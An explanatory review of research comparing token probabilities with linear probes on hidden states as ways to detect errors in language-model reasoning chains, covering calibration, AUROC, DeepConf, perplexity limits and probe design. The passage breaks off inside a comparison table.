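# Token Probabilities and Internal Representations of Truth in Language-Model Reasoning

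## What is being compared, and how is each side measured?

A language model writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. At each point it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities might help researchers judge the model's reasoning, if they drop where the reasoning goes wrong. Researchers can also use the model's internal state, the long lists of numbers it computes on the way to each probability. A small classifier trained on these numbers can often tell correct reasoning from incorrect. The two methods can conflict, as when the model gives a high probability to a wrong step that the classifier marks as an error.

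*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, was asked how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. The model wrote a two-line chain of reasoning, calculating 52 × 5 = 260 litres a day, then 260 × 30 = 7800 litres a week. It should have multiplied by 7 instead of 30, which gives 1820. When the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it answered 5. Their classifier, which used only the model's internal numbers, gave the chain an error score of 0.932 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a correct chain about show tickets, the model also rated its confidence 5, and the classifier gave an error score of 0.004.

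The example is slightly less clear than it looks. The researchers made the model take its top-ranked option at every position, so it must have ranked the 30 above the correct 7. But an option with a probability of only 0.4 can still rank first if all the others are lower, and the paper gives no probabilities for this chain. The classifier also scored the whole chain, not its second line. To say exactly what disagrees with what, we need to know something about how a model produces both sets of numbers.

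### How a model writes

The pieces are tokens, which can be short words, fragments of longer ones, punctuation marks or digits. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) notes that Google's Gemma 2 splits every number into single digits, so "7800" is four tokens and the model predicts each one separately.

Nearly all current language models share a design known as the transformer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, take it apart piece by piece. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it:

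$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + f_i^{(l)}$$

The vector $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at token position $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from the layer's attention heads. Each head assigns weights that sum to 1 to the current position and each earlier position, and uses them to bring a weighted mixture of their information to the current position. Attention can therefore carry information about the 260 in the first line of the milk problem to the position where the model is about to write the second line. The term $f_i^{(l)}$ comes from a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately.

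These vectors are large. Qwen2.5-3B, the model behind the milk example, has 36 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state, according to *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026), so it produces about 74,000 numbers per token that a classifier could use. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

The readout uses far fewer. It takes the hidden state of the final layer only and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, which yields one score $z_v$ for each token $v$ in the model's vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

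$$p(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If the vocabulary held three tokens, with scores of 4, 1 and 0, softmax would give them probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The model takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The same process produces a reasoning chain, in which the model writes out steps before the answer.

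The probabilities at a given position depend only on what one fixed matrix extracts from the last hidden state. Earlier layers may hold information that has faded by the last layer, and the last hidden state may hold information that the matrix barely picks up. The model's internal representations could therefore conflict with its output, though this does not show that they do.

### The probability of a text

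To score a whole chain, multiply the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt $x$ and a text $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the sequence probability, as Zenn and Geiping (2026) write it in *When are likely answers right?*, is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The trouble with this number is that it punishes length. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give a sequence probability of about 0.60. Forty such tokens give about 0.13, although the model was no less sure of any one of them. Researchers therefore usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and divide by the number of tokens:

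$$s(y) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Exponentiating $s(y)$ gives a probability per token, which is 0.95 for both texts. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and Hong, 2025) scores individual reasoning steps this way.

Averaging has its own drawback because it can hide a single low-probability token. If 39 tokens in a forty-token chain have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.05, the per-token average (geometric mean) is still about 0.92. This matters because an error in reasoning is often in a single number, as it is in the milk problem.

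For this reason, Goel and colleagues compare six summaries. The first is the length-averaged log-probability with its sign reversed. The second is the lowest probability that any top-ranked token received, which singles out the weakest point in the text. The third is the average gap between the probabilities of the top token and the runner-up. The other three are the maximum entropy over the text, the average entropy, and the average over the first twenty tokens. Entropy, $H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$, measures how widely the probability spreads over the vocabulary. Two tokens at 0.5 each have an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 0.95 and 0.05 has 0.20. A finding that "token probabilities" fail to detect errors applies only to the summaries that were tested.

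The same text can also receive different confidence scores from the same model, depending on whether the scores are computed before or after the token distribution is adjusted for sampling. Models often sample at a "temperature" below 1, which sharpens the distribution. At a temperature of 0.7, for example, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for two tokens become 0.88 and 0.12. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a study of models that run the same layers several times per token, computes token confidence after such adjustments. Other studies use the unadjusted distribution.

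These numbers all describe the model's prediction of the next token, not whether a statement is true. A correct step might begin with "So", "Thus" or "Hence", and if the model splits its probability among the three, each gets a low probability even though none is wrong. A common mistake can get a high probability. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) makes the more general point that entropy depends only on the model's own predictions, while correctness depends on an outside set of valid answers, and there is no reason in advance to expect the two to correspond. Sometimes they do, and how often is an empirical question.

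The model's stated confidence, such as the 5 out of 5 in the milk example, is another separate quantity. The model writes it token by token, like the rest of its text.

### Reading the hidden states with a probe

The classifier in the milk example is a linear probe. It takes a hidden state $h$, multiplies each number in it by a weight, adds everything up, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

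$$\hat{p}(\text{error} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, not the language model. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and the milk chain's score of 0.932 corresponds to a total of about 2.6.

To train their probe, Yuan and colleagues had the model solve 100 competition mathematics problems and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each reasoning chain. They labelled a chain 1 if its final answer was wrong and 0 if it was right, then fitted weights that gave high scores to the chains labelled 1 and low scores to the rest, with a penalty on large weights. They did this at several layers and kept the layer that did best in cross-validation, where the probe trains on four fifths of the chains and is tested on the remaining fifth, in rotation. For Qwen2.5-3B, the best layer was 27 of 36.

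The penalty and the rotation are needed because the probe can easily overfit. It has one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in the hidden state, and with only 100 examples, some set of weights will nearly always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on the training examples is therefore uninformative, and the probe has to be judged on held-out examples. Yuan and colleagues used 200 further problems for this.

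A held-out test can still be unreliable if a researcher samples several chains per problem and splits them at random, because the probe may then be tested on problems it was trained on. Kirin reports that this kind of leak, between examples from the same source item, inflated results in earlier versions of that work. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, avoid it by splitting their data by problem.

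The classifier is kept simple because a more powerful one could learn to work out the property for itself, and we would then learn little about the model from its success. Goel and colleagues give roughly this reason for using only linear probes. But a simple probe can miss information that the hidden states encode in a shape it doesn't fit. In the addition experiments of Sun and colleagues, the hidden states seem to arrange the digits 0 to 9 in a circle. A probe that placed the digits along a straight line failed at every layer, while one that measured an angle reached about 92% accuracy in the last layers.

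Designs also differ in which activations the probe takes as input. Some researchers average the hidden states over the whole text instead of using only the last token's. Chen and colleagues select the outputs of individual attention heads. *ReProbe* (2025), which scores single reasoning steps, finds that the last token of the step matters most to the score in about 40% of steps.

The usual measure of a score's performance is the AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three wrong chains error scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two correct chains scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The wrong chain has the higher score in five of the six possible pairings of a wrong chain with a correct one (0.4 against 0.6 is the exception), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

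The choice of pairs to count matters. If the two chains in a pair answer different questions, a score can do well just by tracking which questions are hard, but this doesn't help when both chains answer the same question. Kirin separates the two comparisons for probes, and Zenn and Geiping do so for sequence probability, whose link with correctness depends heavily on the comparison used.

AUROC looks only at order. Halve every score in the example and it stays at 0.83. Calibration asks whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean: among steps with a confidence of 0.9, are nine in ten correct? The expected calibration error sorts cases into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch, weighting each bin by its size:

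$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{N_b}{N} \left| \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \right|$$

Suppose 60 of 100 steps have a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of those (80%) are correct. The other 40 have a confidence of 0.6, and 26 of those (65%) are correct. Weighting each group's gap between confidence and accuracy by its share of the steps gives an error of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

A score can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. On a set of science exam questions, Chen and colleagues found that the average token probability of an answer had an AUROC of 0.949, slightly better than the 0.937 of the predictor they trained on hidden states. But the average token probability had a calibration error of 0.223, much worse than the predictor's 0.018.

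### Four things a probe can predict

A probe learns whatever its labels encode, and papers use at least four kinds of label under similar names. The milk chain shows the differences between them fairly well.

| What the probe predicts | After "52 × 5 = 260" | After "260 × 30 = 7800" |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of a statement (the equation alone) | true | true |
| Correctness of the step | correct | wrong |
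| The answer the model is about to give | 7800 | 7800 |
| Eventual success | no | no |

The truth of a statement is the oldest of these targets, and it needs no reasoning chain. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, illustrate it with the question whether Sting is a police officer. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, and a probe on the hidden states scores that answer as incorrect at 0.9. (Sting sang in a band called The Police, so the words keep company in a great deal of text, which is the sort of thing token probabilities pick up.)

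Whether a step is correct depends on context. The equation 260 × 30 = 7800 is true, but it is the wrong step when the problem asks about a week. Probes for step correctness need a label on every step, and such labels are expensive. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite correct steps into incorrect ones, so the incorrect steps in their training data are not mistakes that the model under study made.

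A model's upcoming answer is distinct from the correct answer, but probes for the two can easily be confused. Sun and colleagues gave Gemma 2 sums of three-digit numbers and read its hidden states at the equals sign, just before the answer. They trained one probe to predict the first digit the model would write, another to predict the first digit of the true sum, and a third to predict whether the two would match. In the later layers, all three kinds of probe could reach accuracies above 90%. When the model adds correctly, the first two labels are identical, so a probe for the model's output would look like a probe for the right answer. Sun and colleagues could separate the two because they made sure that the model's answer was wrong in half of their examples.

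Eventual success is whether the chain will end in the right answer. Yuan and colleagues trained their probe on this target, and so did *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which reads the hidden states after only a few tokens of reasoning. This label is the easiest to collect because it only requires comparing the final answer with a key. But it doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound at a given point, since a chain may recover from a flawed step or go wrong after a sound start. Subhnil and colleagues therefore distinguish the outcome of one particular chain from the chance of success at a given point, which they estimate by letting the model continue from that point 8 or 16 times and counting the correct endings.

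A probe that succeeds on one target can fail on another. Goel and colleagues planted a wrong intermediate result in multi-step arithmetic problems and trained probes to detect it. At the best layer, the probes had an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants. The researchers then used the same scores to distinguish cases where the planted error spoiled the final answer from cases where it did not, and the AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.53, about the level of chance.

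### The claim

The comparison is between two scores for the same text, such as a reasoning step or a whole chain. One score is based on the probabilities the model gave to the text's tokens, and the other comes from a probe on the hidden states the model computed over that text. The claim is that the two scores disagree about many texts, and that the hidden-state score more often matches an outside answer key.

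Yuan and colleagues report that, for the model in the milk example, the probe had an AUROC of 0.953 on 200 held-out problems and the sequence log-probability had 0.676. Given a random wrong chain and a random correct chain, the probe would therefore pick out the wrong one about 95 times in 100, and the log-probability about 68 times. The gap is large, but it comes from a favourable model. The probe's held-out AUROC was 0.737 on the larger Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.800 in another test on 89 chains from the same 3B model.

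A probe can be more accurate on average than the model's own probabilities even if the two rarely contradict each other with confidence. Liu and colleagues looked for cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model's probabilities were confidently wrong. In the two older models they tested, such cases were rare on two of three question sets. Most disagreements arose where either the probe or the model had low confidence.

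The probe also has an advantage over the readout because it trains on examples of the task labeled right or wrong. Liu and colleagues note that the probe's better accuracy and calibration may therefore be unsurprising. When they trained one of the models on correct question-answer pairs, its own answers did better than the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two of the three sets, and worse by 1.7 points on the third.

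Researchers often state the claim in grander terms. In a figure caption in their July 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues describe a "dissociation between surface-level generation probabilities and latent cognition". Yuan and colleagues write of the milk chain that "the model knows it is wrong but does not say so". The experiment shows only that a logistic regression trained on 100 labelled chains can extract from layer 27 a number that tends to be high when the answer is wrong. In this literature, "know" and "believe" are shorthand for "can be decoded from the hidden states", and whether the model uses what a probe can decode is a separate question.

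## How well does a chain's probability track whether it is right?

Sequence probability is the easiest score to compute for a reasoning chain, because the model already calculates everything it needs while writing. More probable chains are usually right more often when each chain answers a different question, but this link mostly disappears when they all answer the same question. Sequence probability is therefore little help in picking the best of several attempts at one question.

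### Different questions and repeated attempts

Zenn and Geiping measured how closely a chain's probability tracks its correctness at four levels. They used 14 models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families and up to 500 prompts from each of six benchmarks: MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (exam questions, here in algebra, anatomy and astronomy), MedQA (medical exams), HumanEval (programming) and IFEval (following instructions).

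They also compared eight decoding methods, which are procedures for turning the model's probabilities into text. Four work on one token at a time. Low-temperature sampling sharpens each next-token distribution, while top-k, top-p and ε-sampling cut off its unlikely tail. The other four favor whole texts with high probability. Best-of-N draws N answers and keeps the most probable, and beam search extends several partial answers in parallel and drops the less likely ones. Two "power sampling" methods are designed to draw each text with probability proportional to $P(y \mid x)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is above 1.

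Sharpening each token is different from sharpening whole texts. Suppose a model begins an answer with "First" with probability 0.6 and "Since" with probability 0.4. "First" has ten equally likely continuations and "Since" has only one, so each "First" text has a probability of 0.06 and the "Since" text has 0.4. With $\alpha = 2$, power sampling picks the "Since" text about 82% of the time. Low-temperature sampling with the same exponent begins with "First" 69% of the time, because it can't take the later branching into account.

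| What varies | What stays fixed | Are likelier texts right more often? |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Model, benchmark, method and its setting | Usually, most clearly on MATH500 |
| The attempt | All of these and the question | Not on average, except on MATH500 |
| The method's setting, such as temperature | Model, benchmark, method | About as often no as yes |
| The decoding method | Model, benchmark | Not reliably |

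For the first row, Zenn and Geiping sorted the answers to a benchmark into ten equal groups by log-probability, then correlated each group's average log-probability with its share of correct answers. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the correlation was nearly perfect on MATH500, weaker but still positive on four other benchmarks, and negative on IFEval. The decoding method made little difference.

Correlating group averages makes the link between log-probability and correctness look stronger than it is. If the share of right answers rose evenly from 50% in the lowest group to 59% in the highest, the correlation could be 1, even though log-probability would barely help predict whether any single answer was right. Rank correlations over single answers showed the same pattern, but less extreme, and dividing log-probability by length hardly changed them.

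For the second row, the researchers drew 32 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.25. The rank correlations spread evenly around zero, meaning that likelier answers were right more often on some questions and less often on about as many others. Only MATH500 had a positive average. The correlation tended to be higher on prompts the model usually answered correctly, though with a lot of overlap.

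Differences in question difficulty probably explain much of the contrast between the two rows. A model might answer an easy question correctly nine times in ten, with log-probabilities near −20, and a hard one twice in ten, with log-probabilities near −60. Pooling these answers would produce a strong correlation between log-probability and correctness, even if log-probability did not predict which answers to the same question were right.

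The result for repeated attempts matters for self-consistency, a common technique in which a model answers the same question several times and the most frequent answer is chosen. Zenn and Geiping found that, with ordinary low-temperature samples, plain majority voting usually did better than voting that gives likelier chains more weight.

Searching harder for probable text was no more dependable a way to improve accuracy. Changing a method's settings to search harder almost always made its texts more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. Even with the best setting for each method chosen in hindsight, no method reliably beat low-temperature sampling across the benchmarks. On MATH500, again the exception, voting over power samples mostly beat ordinary voting, but on GPQA and MMLU it mostly did worse.

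Two features of the experiment limit how far these results generalize. Answers drawn at a temperature of 0.25 are nearly all fairly probable, so their probabilities vary less and a correlation with correctness is harder to detect. The researchers also capped answers at 3,072 tokens and switched off the Qwen3 models' long "thinking" mode, whose output often reached the cap, so the results provide little evidence about the long chains of reasoning models.

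### One answer in many wordings

A sequence probability applies to one exact string of tokens, but an answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model could write only three texts in answer to the milk problem. "The farmer collects 1820 litres" has a probability of 0.30, "That makes 1820 litres a week" has 0.25, and "The farmer collects 7800 litres" has 0.45. The most likely text is wrong, although the model gives the right answer a total probability of 0.55.

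In this example, best-of-N with a large N would return the wrong answer, 7800. A plain majority vote over 101 samples would return the right answer, 1820, about 84% of the time. Weighting each vote by its text's probability favors the wrong answer, because each text then counts, on average, in proportion to its probability squared. The right answer gets a weight of $0.30^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.1525$ and the wrong one gets $0.45^2 = 0.2025$. Power sampling with $\alpha = 2$ also weights texts by their squared probabilities, so it would produce the right answer only 43% of the time.

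A real chain of a few hundred tokens could be worded in an enormous number of equivalent ways, each with a tiny probability, and a model rarely writes the same one twice. To estimate the probability of an *answer*, a researcher has to sample many chains and group them by their final answer. Majority voting already does this, which may be part of why it is so hard to improve by adding sequence probabilities.

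### Familiar text

Probability also depends on who wrote the text. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 exam answers by high-school students and 224 by language models to the same 14 problems. Human experts marked both sets. The researchers then split the passages that had lost marks into steps and used Qwen3-8B to measure how predictable each step was from the text before it.

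The average score was 0.110 for the students' passages and 0.327 for the models'. Both sets contained only faulty work, so the gap can't come from one side being right more often. A wrong step can be fairly predictable if a model wrote it and much less so if a student did. But without any passages that earned full marks, the comparison doesn't show whether an author's correct steps are more probable than their incorrect ones.

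At the end of each step, the researchers found the highest probability the model's next-token distribution gave to any token that occurs anywhere in the following step. They then kept the highest value in each passage. This score is also not a sequence probability, and it favours longer steps, which contain more tokens to choose from, and passages with more steps. Ordinary perplexity, which uses every token in the step, gave a gap in the same direction, as did the original score with models from two other families.

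Students write less neatly than machines, but tidier wording didn't make their steps more predictable. When Mao and colleagues had the students' steps rewritten in a standard style, the score fell further, to 0.060. The difference therefore seems to lie in the mathematical moves the students made, or perhaps in the rewriting, which can itself disturb token probabilities.

If a test compares text from different authors, a difference in probability could reflect the change of author as well as any error. In the data of Chen and colleagues, for instance, GPT-4o wrote the incorrect versions of the steps.

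### Length, and the case for filtering by confidence

The most impressive results in favour of token probabilities come from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, who used them to decide which chains get a vote. Their method, DeepConf, starts from a "token confidence" at each position:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_i^{(j)}$$

The sum runs over the $k$ most probable tokens. Token confidence is high when one token dominates, because the other tokens in the sum then have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. With $k = 2$, a split of 0.99 and 0.01 gives 2.31, and an even split gives 0.69. The value doesn't depend on which token the model writes, so the first split gives 2.31 even if the model samples the token with probability 0.01. DeepConf therefore measures how concentrated the model's predictions were along the chain, which is related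 to the chain's probability but not the same.

Fu and colleagues argue that averaging confidence over a whole chain can hide a breakdown in one part of it. They average over sliding windows of up to 2,048 tokens instead, and score a chain by its least confident windows or by its last 2,048 tokens. One option is then to keep only the top 10% of chains and take a vote over their answers, weighting each answer in proportion to its chain's confidence.

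The experiments used 512 chains per problem and covered three reasoning models in 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Weighting votes by whole-chain confidence alone never changed accuracy by more than 0.4 percentage points. Filtering chains by their confidence over the final 2,048 tokens had much larger effects. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy on the 2025 problems of the HMMT mathematics competition rose from 69.6% to 83.9%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B rose from 97.0% to 99.9% on the 2025 AIME competition. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 14 combinations, sometimes only slightly, and fell in three. The largest fall was for GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT, from 92.9% to 88.9%.

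These are large gains, but the HMMT set has only 30 problems, so a 14-point gain is about four more problems solved. Fu and colleagues averaged over 64 runs, which makes the figures steadier for these problems but can't show how the method would do on others.

A more basic worry is that the score might just be measuring length. Shorter chains are right more often, and one hardly needs a confidence score to find them. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested this with a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, sampling 16 chains for each of 200 MATH500 problems and 300 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The comparison is the strict one, between right and wrong chains for the same problem:

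| Score (AUROC, same problem) | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shorter chain first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Preferring the shorter chain worked better than using the confidence score on MATH500 and about equally well on GSM8K. After Mallappa subtracted the part of the confidence score that length could predict, the remainder did no better than guessing.

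The explanation is mostly statistical. The minimum of many values tends to be lower than the minimum of a few. Averaging over 2,048 tokens would largely remove this effect if neighbouring values were unrelated, but confidence drifts slowly, and averaging preserves slow drifts. Mallappa tested this within single long chains. On MATH500, extending the scored portion from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens lowered the minimum by 0.74, but by only 0.15 when the same token values were shuffled into random order.

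Filtering did not consistently help this small model either. On MATH500, a plain vote over all the chains was right 92.0% of the time, and votes over filtered chains were right between 89.0% and 92.0%.

Mallappa's result is too limited to refute DeepConf. Only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare, and the uncertainty around 0.486 runs from 0.372 to 0.607, so a modest signal is still possible. Many chains were also shorter than the window, so their "lowest" confidence was the same as their average. The biggest gain Fu and colleagues report came from scoring the last 2,048 tokens, which doesn't involve a minimum. Mallappa does show that a confidence score needs length as a baseline. Until someone makes that comparison with the larger models and harder problems, it is unclear how much of DeepConf's gain comes from confidence itself.

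### What an average can hide

A high average can hide a very unlikely token. The forty-token chain in the previous section had an average token probability of 0.92 despite one token at 0.05. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that this problem is unavoidable for one simple task and gets worse with length. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low when the model gives the tokens high probability on average.

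The task is to copy a string of bits. After seeing 01010 and a stop symbol, the model should write 01010. The theorem covers transformers whose position information meets a technical condition, which most common designs satisfy, and it assumes greedy decoding. Suppose such a model can copy every opening stretch of some infinite string, giving each correct bit a probability of at least $1 - \gamma$, with $\gamma$ below one half. Then for any margin $\epsilon > 0$ and every sufficiently large length $N$, there is another string of $N$ bits that the model copies wrongly, even though the log-perplexity of the correct copy is below

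$$-\log(1-\gamma) + \epsilon$$

If the model is certain about the first string, so that $\gamma = 0$, this bound can be arbitrarily close to zero.

The proof takes a string that the model copies correctly and flips one bit. Pasten and colleagues (2025) had shown that changing a small enough fraction of the input, other than its last symbol, barely changes these models' output probabilities. One bit is a tiny fraction of a long string, so the model responds almost as it did before and writes the original string, which is now wrong at the flipped position. The model gives the correct bit there a low probability, but the effect of that low probability on the average shrinks as the string grows.

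Suppose a model makes exactly one mistake in a sequence of bits, assigning the correct bit a probability of 0.001 there and 0.999 everywhere else. Its average log-perplexity is 0.69 if the sequence has 10 bits, but 0.008 if it has 1,000, which corresponds to a probability of 0.992 per bit.

Veličković and colleagues also tried this on Google's Gemma 3 4B, using a row of zeros and the same row ending in a 1. As the rows got longer, the probability of the final 1 collapsed while the log-perplexities of the two rows got closer. The results were noisy, partly because Gemma sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

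The theorem proves only that such strings exist, so they may be rare, and copying bits is very different from solving word problems. But the milk chain contains the same type of error.

The same paper shows that perplexity can mislead when it is used to compare models instead of texts. A model that is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and always gives its answer a probability of 0.8 has a log-perplexity of 0.50. A second model that is right 85% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 0.99 has a log-perplexity of 0.70. The second model looks worse despite being more accurate, because log-perplexity heavily penalizes confident mistakes. In an experiment on whether a string contains an odd number of ones, versions of a small model with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate on strings of the lengths it had trained on (a correlation of −0.94). On much longer strings,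 the correlation was positive, so versions with lower perplexity tended to be less accurate.

### Following the probabilities step by step

A single score for a whole chain hides a lot, so the obvious remedy is to score each step separately. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, did this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 GSM8K problems, with one chain per problem. The average log-probability of the first step had a rank correlation of 0.166 with whether the final answer was right. This is weak, especially since probability usually tracks correctness best when comparing chains that answer different questions, as these did.

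Calibration got worse along the chain. Zhao used a fixed formula to turn average log-probabilities into confidences between 0 and 1, and the expected calibration error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. Token probabilities may have little to do with this rise. At the first step, all 300 confidences lay between 0.802 and 0.818, while 63% of the final answers were right, and this gap accounts for nearly all of the 0.186. Zhao notes that average confidence stayed almost constant at later steps. Only 42 chains had an eighth step (25 according to another of the paper's tables), and an error of 0.312 suggests that about half of them ended correctly. The simplest explanation is that long chains ended in wrong answers more often and their confidence scores weren't correspondingly lower.

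The calibration error also depends on the formula used to convert the log-probabilities. Three other formulas, applied to the same log-probabilities, gave an identical ranking of the chains but first-step errors of 0.133, 0.254 and 0.265.

A more serious limitation is that Zhao graded only final answers, so the correlation of 0.166 measures how well an early step's probability predicts a correct final answer. It does not measure whether more probable steps are more often correct.

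Zhao had more success with a different use of probability. After each step, the model finished the solution five times, and Zhao computed the entropy of the five final answers, which is 0 if they all agree. This method counts different wordings of the same answer together, which token probabilities can't do. On all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, chains whose entropy never rose by more than 0.01 from one step to the next were right 93.2% of the time, compared with 81.7% for the rest. On 500 MATH problems, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%.

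Longer chains have more chances for the entropy to rise, so length could again explain part of the link, but in the 300-problem sample the link remained after correcting for length. The method is also not clearly better than voting. When Zhao scored each method only on the 74% of problems where its confidence was highest, a vote over three complete chains was right 70.6% of the time and the entropy method 68.8%.

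The model solved 63% of the problems in the 300-problem sample but about 90% of the full test set. That gap is much too large to be chance, so something else must have differed between the two runs. The 0.166 and the calibration figures both come from the 300-problem run.

### Before and after post-training

Earlier results on models' probabilities were more favourable. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that language models were often well calibrated on multiple-choice and two-option questions. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the base model, which had only learned to predict text, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, made its calibration worse. This finding became widely known, and many researchers concluded that base models have the more trustworthy probabilities.

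Zenn and Geiping's results seem to point the other way. Across different questions, their post-trained models showed mostly positive correlations between log-probability and correctness, while the base models' correlations varied more and were negative on IFEval. They find this somewhat surprising, given the usual view. But they measured correlation rather than calibration, and post-training could damage calibration while preserving or even improving the ranking of answers.

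The older findings also come from an unusually easy case. The answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single letter, which avoids two problems with reasoning chains: the same reasoning can be worded in many ways, and a chain's probability depends on its length.

Zenn and Geiping also found that the correlation across questions tended to be stronger where a model was more accurate, for both base and post-trained models. Sequence probability is therefore likely to be least informative on the benchmarks where a model is least accurate, which is where a warning of errors would be most useful.

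## Can the correctness of a reasoning step be read from hidden states?

Token probabilities are only a weak sign that a chain is going wrong. A probe trained on single steps might do better. Several teams have built such probes, and their accuracy ranges from near chance to fairly high. It depends a lot on the probe's design and on who wrote the wrong steps.

### From attention heads to a confidence score

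Chen and colleagues took correct reasoning steps from the worked solutions in the GSM8K question set and in StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. To get incorrect steps, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the question, the answer, the earlier steps and the correct next step, and asked it to turn that step into an incorrect one of similar length. In the prompt, they suggested wrong numbers, dates or names, faulty logic, and confusions of time or place.

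One of their examples asks whether coral is an animal or a plant. In the correct step, coral polyps catch plankton with their tentacles, and in the wrong one they photosynthesize using yellow algae. (The algae that live inside coral do photosynthesize, so the error is subtler than it looks.)

This procedure produced 8,000 training examples from GSM8K and 7,242 from StrategyQA, plus 1,000 validation examples from each. Each example contains the question, the earlier steps and one candidate next step, labeled 1 if correct and 0 if not. The researchers ran the examples through Meta's LLaMA-2 models and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token, before the layer combines its heads. The 13-billion-parameter model has 40 layers of 40 heads, so each example yields 1,600 vectors of 128 numbers.

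They then trained a separate probe on each head. The probes on the best heads, mostly in the middle layers, classified up to 85% of the validation steps correctly. Luck explains little of the 85%, although picking the best of 1,600 probes does inflate the top score. If every probe guessed between two equally common labels, the luckiest would reach only about 55% on 1,000 examples. A leak of the kind Kirin found is harder to rule out, because each problem contributed several examples.

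To get a single score, Chen and colleagues joined the outputs of the best heads, using as many heads as one layer contains. For the 13B model, that is 40 heads with 128 numbers each, or 5,120 numbers in total. A linear classifier like the one in the milk example maps these numbers to a confidence between 0 and 1.

The training targets are less usual. A classifier trained on plain 0s and 1s tends to become overconfident, so Chen and colleagues used softer targets, a method from Xin Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Lu Wang (2024). First, predictors trained on part of the data assign a confidence to each example in the rest. The researchers sort the examples into bins by this confidence and calculate the share of correct ones in each bin, $\text{acc}(B_i)$. The final predictor then learns to match that share:

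$$L = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \left( \text{acc}(B_i) - \hat{p}(y \mid x) \right)^2$$

Here $B_i$ is the bin that contains the example, $\hat{p}$ is the predictor's confidence and $|D|$ is the number of examples. Suppose 200 examples fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, and 156 of them are correct. All 200 get a target of 0.78, including the 44 wrong ones. The final predictor therefore learns which examples are correct only through the first-round scores. These targets suit calibration and probably account for some of the very low calibration errors that Chen and colleagues report.

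### A test on single answers

Chen and colleagues compared the predictor with token probabilities on four sets of questions, where each question had one right and one wrong answer. They trained a predictor on part of each set and tested it on the rest. The table gives the AUROC for the 13B model. The last-layer predictor, a method from Xin Liu and colleagues, is trained similarly but uses only the final layer's activations.

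| Question set | Form of the answers | Predictor from heads | Last-layer predictor | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Long sentences | 0.907 | 0.881 | 0.480 |
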